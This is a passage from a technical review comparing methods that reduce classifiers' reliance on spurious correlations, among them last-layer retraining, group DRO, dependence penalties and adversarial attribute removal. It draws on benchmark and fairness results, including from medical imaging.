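Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first train a network on the biased data in the standard way. They then freeze every layer except the last and fit a new final layer to a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. This dataset should consist of examples the network has not yet seen. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that a balanced set a quarter of the size of the training data was enough to match methods such as group DRO.

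The earlier margin example helps explain why this works. In that example, the final layer used the background because the few waterbirds on land were all easy to recognise. Balanced new data would contain as many hard-to-recognise waterbirds on land as on water, so using the background would no longer widen the margin.

A new final layer can only recombine features that the network already computes, so its success implies that the representation already contained the core feature, that the old final layer gave it too little weight, and that erasing the background was unnecessary.

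*Change is Hard* tested rebalancing by training a network's earlier layers and final layer separately, each either in the standard way or on rebalanced data. On datasets where spurious correlation was the main problem, training the final layer on rebalanced data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while doing the same for the earlier layers lowered it by 0.3. On datasets where some attribute values were simply rare, rebalancing helped slightly for the earlier layers (1.1 points) but not for the final layer.

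Most of these networks started from weights pretrained on large collections of images or text, which may be where the core features came from. With standard training alone, one type of network reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.2% on Waterbirds after pretraining on 1.2 million labelled images, and 82.7% after pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram images. Retraining the last layer raised these figures to 80.4% and 87.5%, so better pretraining cut the gain from retraining from 29 points to 5.

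Last-layer retraining also benefits from extra data. In *Change is Hard*, it uses the validation set, which for Waterbirds contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. A similar method in the study, which retrains the last layer on rebalanced training data, had a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.0% using the validation set. On CelebA, whose validation set is about as skewed as its training set, the difference was smaller, at 87.2% compared with 90.4%.

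### Twenty methods under one protocol

*Change is Hard* compares 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method and dataset, the team tried 16 random combinations of settings, then trained models with the best combination using three random seeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the datasets. In the first column, the methods could use the attribute, and the team chose settings by worst-group accuracy on the test data. In the second, the attribute was unavailable both for training and for choosing settings, so methods that need groups formed them from the labels alone.

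| Method | Attribute known | Attribute unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| Last-layer retraining, training data | 70.4% | 66.1% |
| Balanced sampling | 69.8% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 64.5% |
| Last-layer retraining, validation data | 67.8% | 66.2% |
| Standard training | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| IRM | 60.8% | – |
| MMD penalty | 59.7% | – |

The averages are rough, because for three datasets the summary uses figures that differ from the worst-group accuracies in the detailed results. Without those three, reweighting still ranks first and the MMD penalty still ranks below standard training. The top four methods are within 1.2 points of each other, which is too close to choose between them.

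The MMD penalty's low rank is weaker evidence against dependence penalties than it may seem. The study tested the version that ignores the label and did not include a conditional penalty. Most of the MMD penalty's deficit comes from its poor result on CelebA. Over the other eleven datasets, it averages 62.9%, slightly above standard training (61.9%) but well below reweighting (69.1%). On CheXpert, its results are identical to those of standard training on every measure, including the standard deviations, so that entry is probably not a real test of the penalty.

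The team also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on the worse of the two labels. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct. On CelebA, precision on the worse label was 76.4% with standard training and 61.5% with group DRO. On CheXpert, it fell from 37.6% to 28.3%. A hospital that must follow up every positive result might reasonably prefer the model with the lower worst-group accuracy.

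### When there are only eight counterexamples

Delzer and Bender made the problem harder by using very little data. Most of their tests had 800 training images and 200 validation images. Each rare group made up 1% of these, or eight training images and two validation images. In the symmetric version, the attribute matched the label in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, attribute values were split evenly for one label and 98 to 2 for the other. Delzer and Bender trained small networks from random weights, then applied each remedy to the trained networks.

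The comparison includes a close relative of a dependence penalty, called RR-ClArC. Using examples with one label, it finds the direction v in which the network's features change with the attribute:

v = Cov(φ(X), A) / Var(A)

It then fine-tunes the network with λ(∇f · v)² added to the loss, where ∇f is the gradient of the model's score with respect to the features. For a yes-or-no attribute, v is the difference between the average features of the two attribute values. If only a linear final layer follows the features, ∇f · v is the gap in average score between, say, waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and its square is the squared MMD with a linear kernel for that label. At earlier layers, the penalty limits how sensitive the score is to small changes in the features along v.

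Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes the training data instead. It alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and an expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label, which gives the rare groups more examples.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent when the methods that need groups were given the correct ones. In Squares, the label is the brightness of a small square and the attribute is the brightness of the background. In the smiling task, the attribute is the opacity of a watermark. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from two hospitals, with cancer as the label. Follicles is a real dataset of 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, where the label is the follicle's stage of development and the attribute is its size.

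| Test | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Average of all nine tests | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 60.5 | 63.4 |

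Last-layer retraining, one of the best methods on Waterbirds, has the lowest average of the four remedies here. It reused only 32 of the training images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and the final layer barely changed. Follicles supplied 372 images for retraining. The network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, and last-layer retraining had the best result in the table.

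In Delzer and Bender's own experiments, CFKD, which also fine-tuned only the last layer, raised worst-group accuracy on symmetric Squares from 1.8% to 88.3%. The frozen layers must therefore have contained the core feature, even in a network that had no pretraining and relied almost entirely on the background. This result counts against their suggestion that changing only the last layer may also be too little when the features are simple, as in Squares. Last-layer retraining lacked the data to use the core feature.

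The conditions favoured CFKD. Bender helped develop the method, and the expert in these tests was a second network trained on unbiased data that the other methods did not use. Group DRO was at a disadvantage because developers normally use it from the start of training, not on a network that has already fitted the data. RR-ClArC's lead over group DRO is encouraging for penalties when counterexamples are scarce, but it followed an extensive search over settings, and small changes to those settings could alter its results drastically.

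### How the validation data change the ranking

Developers need some way to choose settings and decide when to stop training. If they know the attribute only in the validation data, they can still choose by worst-group accuracy there. *Change is Hard* ran its comparison under three levels of knowledge. The worst-group accuracies on CelebA were:

| Method | Known throughout | Known only for validation | Unknown |
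|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining, validation data | 90.4% | 86.3% | 73.7% |
| Reweighting | 89.7% | 81.5% | 69.6% |
| Group DRO | 89.0% | 78.5% | 68.3% |
| Balanced sampling | 87.4% | 82.2% | 74.1% |
| Standard training | 62.6% | 57.6% | 57.6% |

Balanced sampling does worse than the other three remedies when the attribute is known throughout and slightly better when it is unknown. In the last two columns, it balances only the labels, which still helps on CelebA because the worst group, blond men, has the rarer label.

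The choice of validation score can matter as much as the choice of method. For many trained models, the team measured how much worst-group accuracy would be lost by stopping where a given score was best instead of at the best possible point. Stopping at the highest average accuracy lost 10.2 points across the 12 datasets, with losses of 18.6 on CelebA and 30.9 on CheXpert. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst-performing label lost only 2.4 points, without using the attribute.

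That rule depends on the rare groups lowering the accuracy of one label more than the other. In the set of 100 photographs, the background classifier is right for 90% of waterbirds and 90% of landbirds, while the bird classifier is right for 80% of each. Choosing the classifier with the highest accuracy on its worst label would therefore select the background classifier. A developer with evenly balanced labels and a strong shortcut still needs validation examples with known attributes.

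Two validation images per group are too few to choose a model's settings reliably. In Delzer and Bender's tests, one misclassified image in a rare group changed that group's validation accuracy by 50 points and the average over the four groups by 12.5. A method that removes the direction v from the representation had its highest validation accuracy on the asymmetric hair-colour task when applied after the first layer, but its highest test accuracy when applied after the sixth. Searching over many settings makes the problem worse, since some model is likely to classify both of a group's images correctly by luck.

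### Inferring the groups from a model's mistakes

If nobody recorded the attribute, the mistakes of a biased model may reveal it. For example, a model that classifies birds by background will misclassify birds photographed against an unusual background. Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu and colleagues (2021), trains a first model in the standard way but stops early, before it can memorise the exceptions. It then trains a second model on the full training set, with the examples the first model got wrong repeated several times.

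Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive when such mistakes are informative. Suppose the attribute matches the label in a share ρ of the examples, and the first model gives the answer that the attribute suggests except with probability ε. It then gets a typical example wrong with probability ε and a counterexample wrong with probability 1 − ε. By Bayes' rule, the share of counterexamples among its mistakes is

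(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, how useful the mistakes are depends heavily on ε. The last column gives the counterexamples' share of the total weight if each mistake counts 20 times in the second model's training.

| ε | Counterexamples among the mistakes | Counterexamples' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 72% | 43% |
| 0.10 | 32% | 25% |
| 0.30 | 11% | 10% |

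Inferring groups from mistakes therefore requires a first model that depends almost entirely on the shortcut. If the model has also learned part of the core feature, its mistakes include many hard or mislabelled examples from the common groups. If it trains for too long, it makes no mistakes on the training data. The feature it learns first must also be the spurious one. If the task were to label the habitat, the same photographs would lead to the same division, but the background would then be the core feature, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the two cases.

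JTT's results depend on tuning. Garg and colleagues cite earlier papers in which its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. In *Change is Hard*, it reached only 72.0% and 70.0%, even though the team chose its settings using the test data. When the team chose settings without using the attribute, JTT scored 48.3% on CelebA, lower than standard training.

Other methods are designed to find more accurate groups. XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the data and uses each network's confident mistakes on the other half, where it has not memorised the counterexamples. EIIL searches for the division of the data that maximises an invariance penalty. GEORGE clusters the representations of a standard network.

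Garg and colleagues' method, the neural classification tree, keeps the inferred groups in the finished model. It begins with one output for each label. After the first round of training, it splits each output into an "easy" one for the examples it classified correctly and a "hard" one for the rest, then trains again. The output with the highest score gives both the predicted label and the inferred subgroup. The lowest validation accuracy among the inferred groups determines when the splitting stops. The method's worst-group accuracy matched or approached that of the best earlier methods.

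The inferred groups were only partly right. The hard outputs received 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men. In a collection of skin images where many benign lesions appear beside a coloured patch, they received only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch. The tree can reveal a difficult subgroup of images, but a person still has to look at them and decide what they have in common.

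### The damage from wrong groups

If the groups are wrong, group DRO can have no difference in accuracy between them to correct. Suppose someone divides the 100 photographs by type of bird and the direction it faces, and one in ten birds in each group has the unusual background. The background classifier is then 90% accurate in all four groups, so the group weights never change. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou et al., 2021) gives a toy example in which group DRO's robust accuracy fell from 95.8% with correct groups to 83.1% with imperfect ones.

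Delzer and Bender tested inferred groups on images. They computed heatmaps showing which parts of each image had influenced the prediction, then clustered similar heatmaps. For the background brightness in Squares, the clusters were almost perfect. For the symmetric smiling task, only 20% of the images placed in one rare group and 58% of those in the other belonged there. They could not find usable groups for gender. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they had to mark the clusters by hand, with some knowledge of what to look for.

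In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, replacing the correct groups with inferred ones lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 75.6% to 38.6%, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%. On the smiling task, however, the same change raised it from 4.8% to 40.8%. That improvement was probably due to luck in choosing a model with two validation images per rare group, since poor labels cannot plausibly explain it. The drop on Camelyon17 may therefore be partly luck too.

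The clusters sometimes captured a different attribute from the intended one. In Camelyon17, they captured a black bar that covered part of some images and happened to appear with only one label. This could alert a developer to a bar they might otherwise have missed. But a remedy built on those clusters would correct for the bar and not for the difference between hospitals.

### Where a penalty still offers something

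Dependence penalties do not solve the problem of missing attribute records, since they also need the attribute, or a guess at it, during training. Last-layer retraining requires less labeling, because a developer has to label only the small balanced dataset.

Penalties are more useful when the attribute is continuous. Group DRO and subsampling need groups, so developers must divide the attribute into ranges, as Delzer and Bender did when they split background brightness into dark and bright. Balancing those two groups leaves any association within each group intact. If the darkest backgrounds mostly go with one label and the moderately dark ones with the other, brightness still predicts the label after balancing. Distance correlation and HSIC use the actual values and can detect this remaining association. Reweighting can handle a continuous attribute in principle, but the developer must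 first estimate how often each label occurs at each value, and small errors for rare combinations produce extreme weights.

Correcting for several attributes at once causes a similar difficulty. Two labels, two sexes, five hospitals and ten age bands make 200 groups, or an average of five patients per group in a dataset of 1,000. Many of those groups would be empty, so subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no data. Kernel and distance penalties can work without examples in every group. Neither comparison in this section tests that advantage, because Delzer and Bender corrected for one attribute at a time and *Change is Hard* treats each combination of sex and race as one value of a single attribute. *Change is Hard* also cites evidence that reducing dependence on one spurious attribute can increase dependence on another, which is a reason to include every recorded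 attribute in the penalty.

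## When does a dependence penalty fail or do harm?

A dependence penalty can be zero on the training data while the model still depends on the attribute when given new data. A penalty that removes the dependence can also make the model worse, for example by lowering accuracy in every group. Researchers have proposed remedies for most of these problems but have tested only some of the remedies.

### Penalties that vanish when the model fits the training data

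Once a network fits every training label, a conditional penalty on its predicted probabilities is close to zero. The network may still give new images of waterbirds on land a low probability of being waterbirds, but the penalty can no longer correct this.

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, studied this failure in MinDiff, a penalty that comes with the TensorFlow software library. MinDiff is the MMD between the predictions for the two attribute values, computed only on examples with the positive label, so it enforces conditional independence for only that label. On CelebA, where the positive label was blond hair, they compared the shares of blond men and blond women that a network failed to label as blond. They varied the network's width, the number of channels in its first block. Networks with a width of about 11 or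 more could fit all the training data. The gaps below are in percentage points on test data, averaged over ten runs.

| Width | Fits all training data | Gap without penalty | Gap with MinDiff, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| 9 | No | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| 19 | Yes | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| 64 | Yes | 42.5 | 41.6 |

The penalty clearly helped only the smallest network, and even there most of the gap remained. In a network large enough to fit the data, the prediction loss and the training gap both reached zero after about 20,000 of 48,000 steps, so the penalty had nothing to reduce for the remaining steps.

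A marginal penalty does not vanish in this way, but only because it conflicts with accuracy when the label and attribute are associated. Reweighting removes that conflict, so the marginal penalty can then vanish too. A penalty on the representation, like the one Makar and colleagues use, can stay active even after reweighting.

Another solution is to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Veldanda and colleagues tested early stopping, weight decay and a method called flooding, which replaces the prediction loss L with |L − b| + b. When L falls below the chosen level b, training pushes it back up, so it never settles at zero. To compare the methods, they set separate decision thresholds for men and women that kept the gap within 10 points, then measured the test error. Unlike the penalty, using separate thresholds requires knowing a person's sex at prediction time.

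| Test error on CelebA | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
| MinDiff and weight decay of 0.1 | 6.15% | 5.82% | 6.57% |
| MinDiff and early stopping | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
| MinDiff and flooding, b = 0.1 | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

In the largest network, MinDiff alone was worse than no penalty, but MinDiff with early stopping or flooding was much better. The comparison does not include an unpenalised network with early stopping or flooding, so part of the gain may come from these methods alone. The penalty probably contributed too, because with early stopping the error fell from 5.45% to 4.70% as λ rose from 0.5 to 1.5.

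The best remedy depended on the dataset. On Waterbirds, early stopping and weight decay helped considerably, but flooding helped only a little. The stopping rule also mattered. On CelebA, the largest network's error was 4.70% when training stopped based on the validation prediction loss alone, and 6.80% when that loss included the penalty.

### Penalties that fit the noise in the training data

Developers could also compute the penalty on held-out examples, which the network has not fitted. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried this on CheXpert in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They wanted a model to have the same AUC for men and women on each of five conditions. The table shows the average difference in AUC.

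| Method | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Conditional penalty on training data | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Marginal penalty on training data | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Conditional penalty on validation data | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Marginal penalty on validation data | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that the networks overfitted the penalties, even on held-out data. But the test set has only 234 images, so chance could explain much of the variation in the last column. On the validation set of about 45,000 images, the unpenalised model's gap was already under 0.01, so the penalties had almost nothing to correct. These penalties also target the predicted probabilities, not the AUC.

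The same study has better evidence from face recognition, with 9,177 test images. Penalizing the difference in loss between men and women made the network fairer on the training faces but left the accuracy gap on new faces about the same.

Overfitting is also likely when few examples have a recorded attribute. *FRAPPE* (2023) describes an experiment with MinDiff on the Adult dataset where only 0.1% of the training examples had a recorded attribute. The gap in false positive rates quickly vanished on the training data but kept growing on the test data. When many more examples had a recorded attribute, the gap was small on both, so recording it more often is an effective remedy here. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes applying the penalty only while fine-tuning the last layer, which has far fewer parameters to overfit with.

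Makar and colleagues guard against overfitting by checking the MMD on validation data. They tested this check and the other parts of their method separately on images of gulls and warblers, with 90% of the training birds on their usual background. Training with the reweighted penalty improved results the most. The validation check improved them further, especially when the test data differed greatly from the training data.

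The check can reject a model with a small MMD but not one with a much larger MMD, because it uses a t-test to compare the average MMD over five parts of the validation data with zero. Values of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 average 0.3 but vary too much for the test to reject the model. The test does reject a model with values of 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06, which average only 0.05. A developer should therefore look at the size of the MMD as well as its significance.

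Small batches make the penalty noisy during training too. Suppose a model's outputs have the same average on both backgrounds and a standard deviation of σ. With n examples from each background, the squared difference between the batch averages is 2σ²/n on average. For σ = 0.3 and n = 2, this is 0.09, more than double the 0.04 that a true gap of 0.2 would contribute. The network can reduce this noise term only by making its outputs vary less, which does not address any dependence on the background. With n = 50, the noise term falls to 0.0036.

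Small batches hurt conditional penalties most because these penalties split each batch by label. In the bird experiments by Makar and colleagues, larger batches reduced the conditional penalty's disadvantage in accuracy, but its AUC varied more between runs than the reweighted method's at every batch size. Ambiguous backgrounds also hurt the conditional penalty more than they hurt the other methods.

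### Attributes that survive removal

An adversary can perform at chance during training even though the representation still contains the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg (2018, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*) trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They trained an adversary to predict the race, gender or age of the tweet's author from the representation. Race was a proxy inferred from the author's language and location. The data had equal numbers of every combination of label and attribute, so guessing would be right half the time.

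By the end of training, the adversaries' accuracy was about 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze each network and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary to recover the attribute.

| Task and attribute | Attribute recovered, no adversary | Attribute recovered, with adversary | Task accuracy, without / with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% / 64.7% |
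| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% / 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% / 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% / 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable information about race on the sentiment task, but very little about gender. On 166,000 tweets not used in training, a new classifier recovered race in 59.7% of cases, more often than on the original data. The network had learned to defeat one particular adversary, which was still changing as the network changed.

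Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, several adversaries at once and a greater weight on the adversary's loss. Each change helped somewhat, but none removed the attribute completely. With a weight above 5, training became unstable and the network could not learn the main task. The adversary's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of success, and developers should test a finished network with a newly trained classifier. Kernel and distance penalties do not require training two networks against each other, but networks trained with them need the same test. In the X-ray comparison by Müller and colleagues, a simple classifier could still recover patients' sex whichever method was used.

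Incomplete removal matters less if the model does not use what remains. The 2026 paper *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* notes that many studies show that X-ray models encode sex, age and race, but few directly test whether this information affects the models' diagnoses. Methods that remove demographic information assume that it affects them.

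### Core features removed along with the attribute

Some methods train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the representation, then remove the features that the probe uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may also use core features, even when the attribute's own features predict it perfectly. This happens because training favors wide margins, which also leads classifiers to use shortcuts.

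Swapping the roles in the earlier margin example shows how this happens. The bird score b is 2 for every waterbird and −2 for every landbird. The background score s is positive for water and negative for land. Among birds on their usual background, the hardest backgrounds to recognise have scores of 1 or −1. The few other birds all have clear backgrounds, with scores of at least 4 or at most −4. The maximum-margin probe for the background puts a weight of 0.4 on the background score and 0.3 on the bird score.

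Null-space projection removes the part of the representation that lies along the probe's direction. In this example, it changes the bird score from b to

b′ = 0.64b − 0.48s

After the projection, a waterbird on clear water (s = 4) has a bird score of −0.64, and a waterbird on clear land (s = −4) has a score of 3.2. Before the projection, a classifier that used only the sign of the bird score ignored the background and classified both birds correctly. The projection makes this classifier depend on the background, so it misclassifies the first bird as a landbird.

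Developers usually repeat the projection until no probe can predict the attribute. Kumar and colleagues show that each projection shrinks the representation and that enough projections can reduce it to zero, leaving a classifier that can only guess. They confirmed these problems on artificial data and three text tasks. The projections removed more information about the label when the label and attribute were more strongly correlated.

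Adversarial training can fail for a related reason. Two representations may both limit the adversary to 50% accuracy and allow perfect prediction of the label. If the one that uses the attribute has the wider margin for the label, training selects it. In most of the datasets, adversarially trained networks kept about as much of the attribute's features as standard networks did.

Balancing the data does not reliably solve this, since Elazar and Goldberg's data were already balanced and adversarial removal was still incomplete. Conditional penalties address the cause more directly. In this example, the bird score is constant among birds with the same label, so it gives no information about the background there, and a conditional penalty does not penalize the model for using it. The proofs by Kumar and colleagues do not cover MMD, HSIC or distance correlation, but experiments by Kavak and colleagues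 suggest that conditional kernel penalties can also remove some information about the label.

### Lower accuracy within every group

The largest study of penalties on clinical data found that they usually worked as intended but made the models worse. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, used records from three American databases, the largest with about eight million patients, to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. The attributes were age, sex, and race and ethnicity, and the study covered 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute.

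For each combination, the experiments tested six penalties at ten strengths. The penalties enforced marginal independence, conditional independence, or conditional independence only among patients who had the outcome. Each of these three types had two versions, one based on MMD and the other on differences in average predictions.

The penalties usually reduced the dependence they targeted, but performance within groups fell almost everywhere. When the attribute was age and the outcome was readmission, one penalty reduced a measure of marginal dependence from 0.041 to 0.001, but the AUC fell substantially for every age group. Sometimes a penalty didn't reduce even the dependence it targeted. At its greatest strength, the penalty for patients who had been readmitted slightly increased the dependence on sex, from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

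These results do not rule out using penalties against spurious correlations. Pfohl and colleagues tested the models on patients from the same databases as the training data, where any shortcut would still work. They also gave the models the patients' age, sex and race as inputs. Age, at least, is more than a shortcut here, since 0.6% of Stanford patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89. Making predictions marginally independent of age therefore conflicts with accuracy. Pfohl and colleagues did not combine the penalties with reweighting or test whether the penalties would help if the association between these attributes and the outcome changed.

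Even when equal accuracy is a reasonable goal, a penalty can achieve it by lowering accuracy for the group on which the model does better. Suppose a model detects a disease in 90% of ill men and 70% of ill women. A penalty on the difference between these rates is zero whether both are 90% or both are 70%. If the model cannot improve its predictions for women, it can reduce the penalty only by doing worse on men. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) studies this effect, which is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains that most fairness measures require groups to be equal without specifying at what level. Levelling down is therefore often the way to satisfy the measure with the smallest loss of overall accuracy.

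Cherepanova and colleagues found an example in face recognition. They trained a network with an adversary that tried to identify gender, and penalised the features of men's images.

| Weight on the adversary | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 89.5% | 4.6 points |
| 1 | 92.1% | 88.8% | 3.3 points |
| 2 | 89.6% | 87.2% | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 87.7% | 85.9% | 1.8 points |

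The gap shrank by more than half, but accuracy fell for both groups. When the researchers penalised the features of women's images instead, the gap grew to 8.4 points.

The alternative is to maximize accuracy in the worst-performing group, as group DRO does, instead of aiming for equality between groups. On the X-ray validation data, Cherepanova and colleagues found that this raised average AUC from 0.753 to 0.758 for men and 0.762 for women. It avoided levelling down there, but the gain was small.

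A dependence penalty does not always cause levelling down. On Waterbirds, conditional penalties gave much higher accuracy on balanced test data than standard training did, because relying on the background had been causing the errors on birds in unusual settings. If a group does worse for some other reason, such as poorer images, removing the attribute cannot improve its predictions. Developers should therefore report accuracy for every group, since a smaller gap alone does not show whether the worse-off group improved or the better-off group got worse.

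### Losing a feature that was helping

Removing a spurious feature can also reduce accuracy when a model has too little data to learn the core features fully. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) analyses this in linear regression with more features than training examples. In this setting, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and training selects the one with the smallest norm.

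Suppose, for example, that the correct score for a bird is the sum of a bill score and a foot score. The only training photograph has a bill score of 1, a background score of 1 and a correct score of 1. Its foot score is 0 because the feet are hidden. If the model can't use the background, the shortest weight vector that fits the photograph has weights of 1 for the bill and 0 for the feet. If the model can use the background, the weights are 0.5 for the bill, 0 for the feet and 0.5 for the background.

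Now consider new birds whose feet are visible but whose bills are hidden.

| New bird | Correct score | Prediction with background | Prediction without background |
|---|---|---|---|
| On water, background score 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| On land, background score −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Removing the background increases the error for the bird on water from 0.5 to 1 and reduces it for the bird on land from 1.5 to 1. The model never learned to use the feet, and on water the background partly made up for this. If 90% of new birds of this kind are on water, removing the background increases the average error from 0.6 to 1.

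Khani and Liang determine exactly when removing the spurious feature raises or lowers each group's error in noiseless regression of this kind. They show that removal can reduce accuracy even when every label occurs equally often with every value of the feature, so reweighting the data to that balance does not fully solve the problem. They found similar effects in experiments with nonlinear models on toxic comments and CelebA.

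Their remedy is a form of self-training, in which a model's predictions on unlabelled examples serve as extra training labels. In those experiments, it removed the spurious feature without reducing overall accuracy. In the bird example, more photographs with visible feet would let the model learn the missing weight. A penalty is safer when the core features vary enough in the data for the model to predict well without the shortcut.

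### One shortcut replaced by another

A model that can no longer use one shortcut may rely more on another. Suppose a linear model scores the bird, the background and a watermark, and each score is 1 in every training photograph, as is the target. The weights with the smallest Euclidean norm that fit the target are 1/3 on each. If a penalty removes the background, they become 1/2 on the bird and 1/2 on the watermark. For a bird on its usual background but with the wrong watermark, scored −1, the penalty therefore lowers the prediction from 1/3 to 0.

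Khani and Liang found that removing one spurious feature can make a model depend more on others. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) also cites work by Li and colleagues showing that mitigating one shortcut increases dependence on others. *MiMu* (2025) found that image models relied heavily on backgrounds and much less on watermarks. A developer who checks for shortcuts only before adding a penalty could overlook a weak one that the model relies on more afterward.

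UrbanCars is a set of composite car images with two shortcuts, the background and a second object beside the car. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compares methods by how far their accuracy falls below its level on ordinary test data when one or both shortcuts point to the wrong label. The table shows three of the methods. Sebra, which uses no attribute labels, and Peel, which intervenes on a list of shortcuts written by a person, are not dependence penalties.

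| Method | Drop, misleading background | Drop, misleading object | Drop, both misleading | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 8.3 points | 10.1 points | 61.4 points | 20.0% |
| Sebra | 3.8 points | 14.8 points | 23.2 points | 60.3% |
| Peel | 0.5 points | 2.1 points | None | 94.1% |

Sebra reduced dependence on the background, but its average drop in accuracy with misleading objects was larger than standard training's. Sebra's drop had a standard deviation of 8 points across three runs, so the increase may be due to chance. Peel's result shows that it is possible to correct both shortcuts together when someone has identified them.

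Standard training lost at most about 10 points when one shortcut was misleading but 61 when both were, so testing one attribute at a time can miss most of the problem.

A fairness penalty can similarly move a disparity from one attribute to another. In the X-ray study by Cherepanova and colleagues, a penalty on the difference in loss between men and women reduced their AUC gap for one lung condition from 0.088 to 0.016, but the differences between age groups grew. This result is tentative because it also comes from the 234 test images.

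Penalising all recorded attributes together can help, as it did in Kavak and colleagues' test with computer-generated shapes. But the penalty cannot cover attributes that nobody recorded, and it may increase dependence on them.

### Do fair models stay fair at new hospitals?

A hospital may buy a model trained elsewhere, so a penalty is more useful if its benefits carry over to new hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues investigated whether they do, on a large scale, in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023). *Nature Medicine* published a later version as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), but the figures here come from the 2023 preprint.

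The team trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks and four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined). The six training methods included standard training, resampling, group DRO, an ordinary adversary and an adversary that takes the label into account. The team defined fairness as equal rates of missed illness across groups, which is conditional independence among patients who are ill. They also measured how well a simple classifier could recover each attribute from a model's representation.

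On the Boston data, models that encoded more demographic information tended to be less fair. For the task of recognising X-rays with no abnormality, the correlation between how strongly models encoded age and how unfair they were across age groups was 0.82. Standard models for detecting an enlarged heart had a fairness gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40. Group DRO and the adversary could close this gap with little change in overall AUC, a better result than Pfohl and colleagues had with clinical records.

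Models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups also tended to have larger gaps in calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) on the task of recognising X-rays with no abnormality. For age groups, the correlation between the two gaps was −0.85. A doctor who reads the model's output as a probability could then systematically overestimate or underestimate risk for one group.

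The researchers also tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. Models with a higher AUC in Boston tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative for five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and only weakly positive for three.

Moving a model to another hospital can raise its error rate more for some groups than for others. In one test, a standard model trained on CheXpert missed illness about equally often in men and women. On the Boston data, the rate of missed illness rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A penalty computed on CheXpert could not have corrected this gap, because the gap appeared only after the move.

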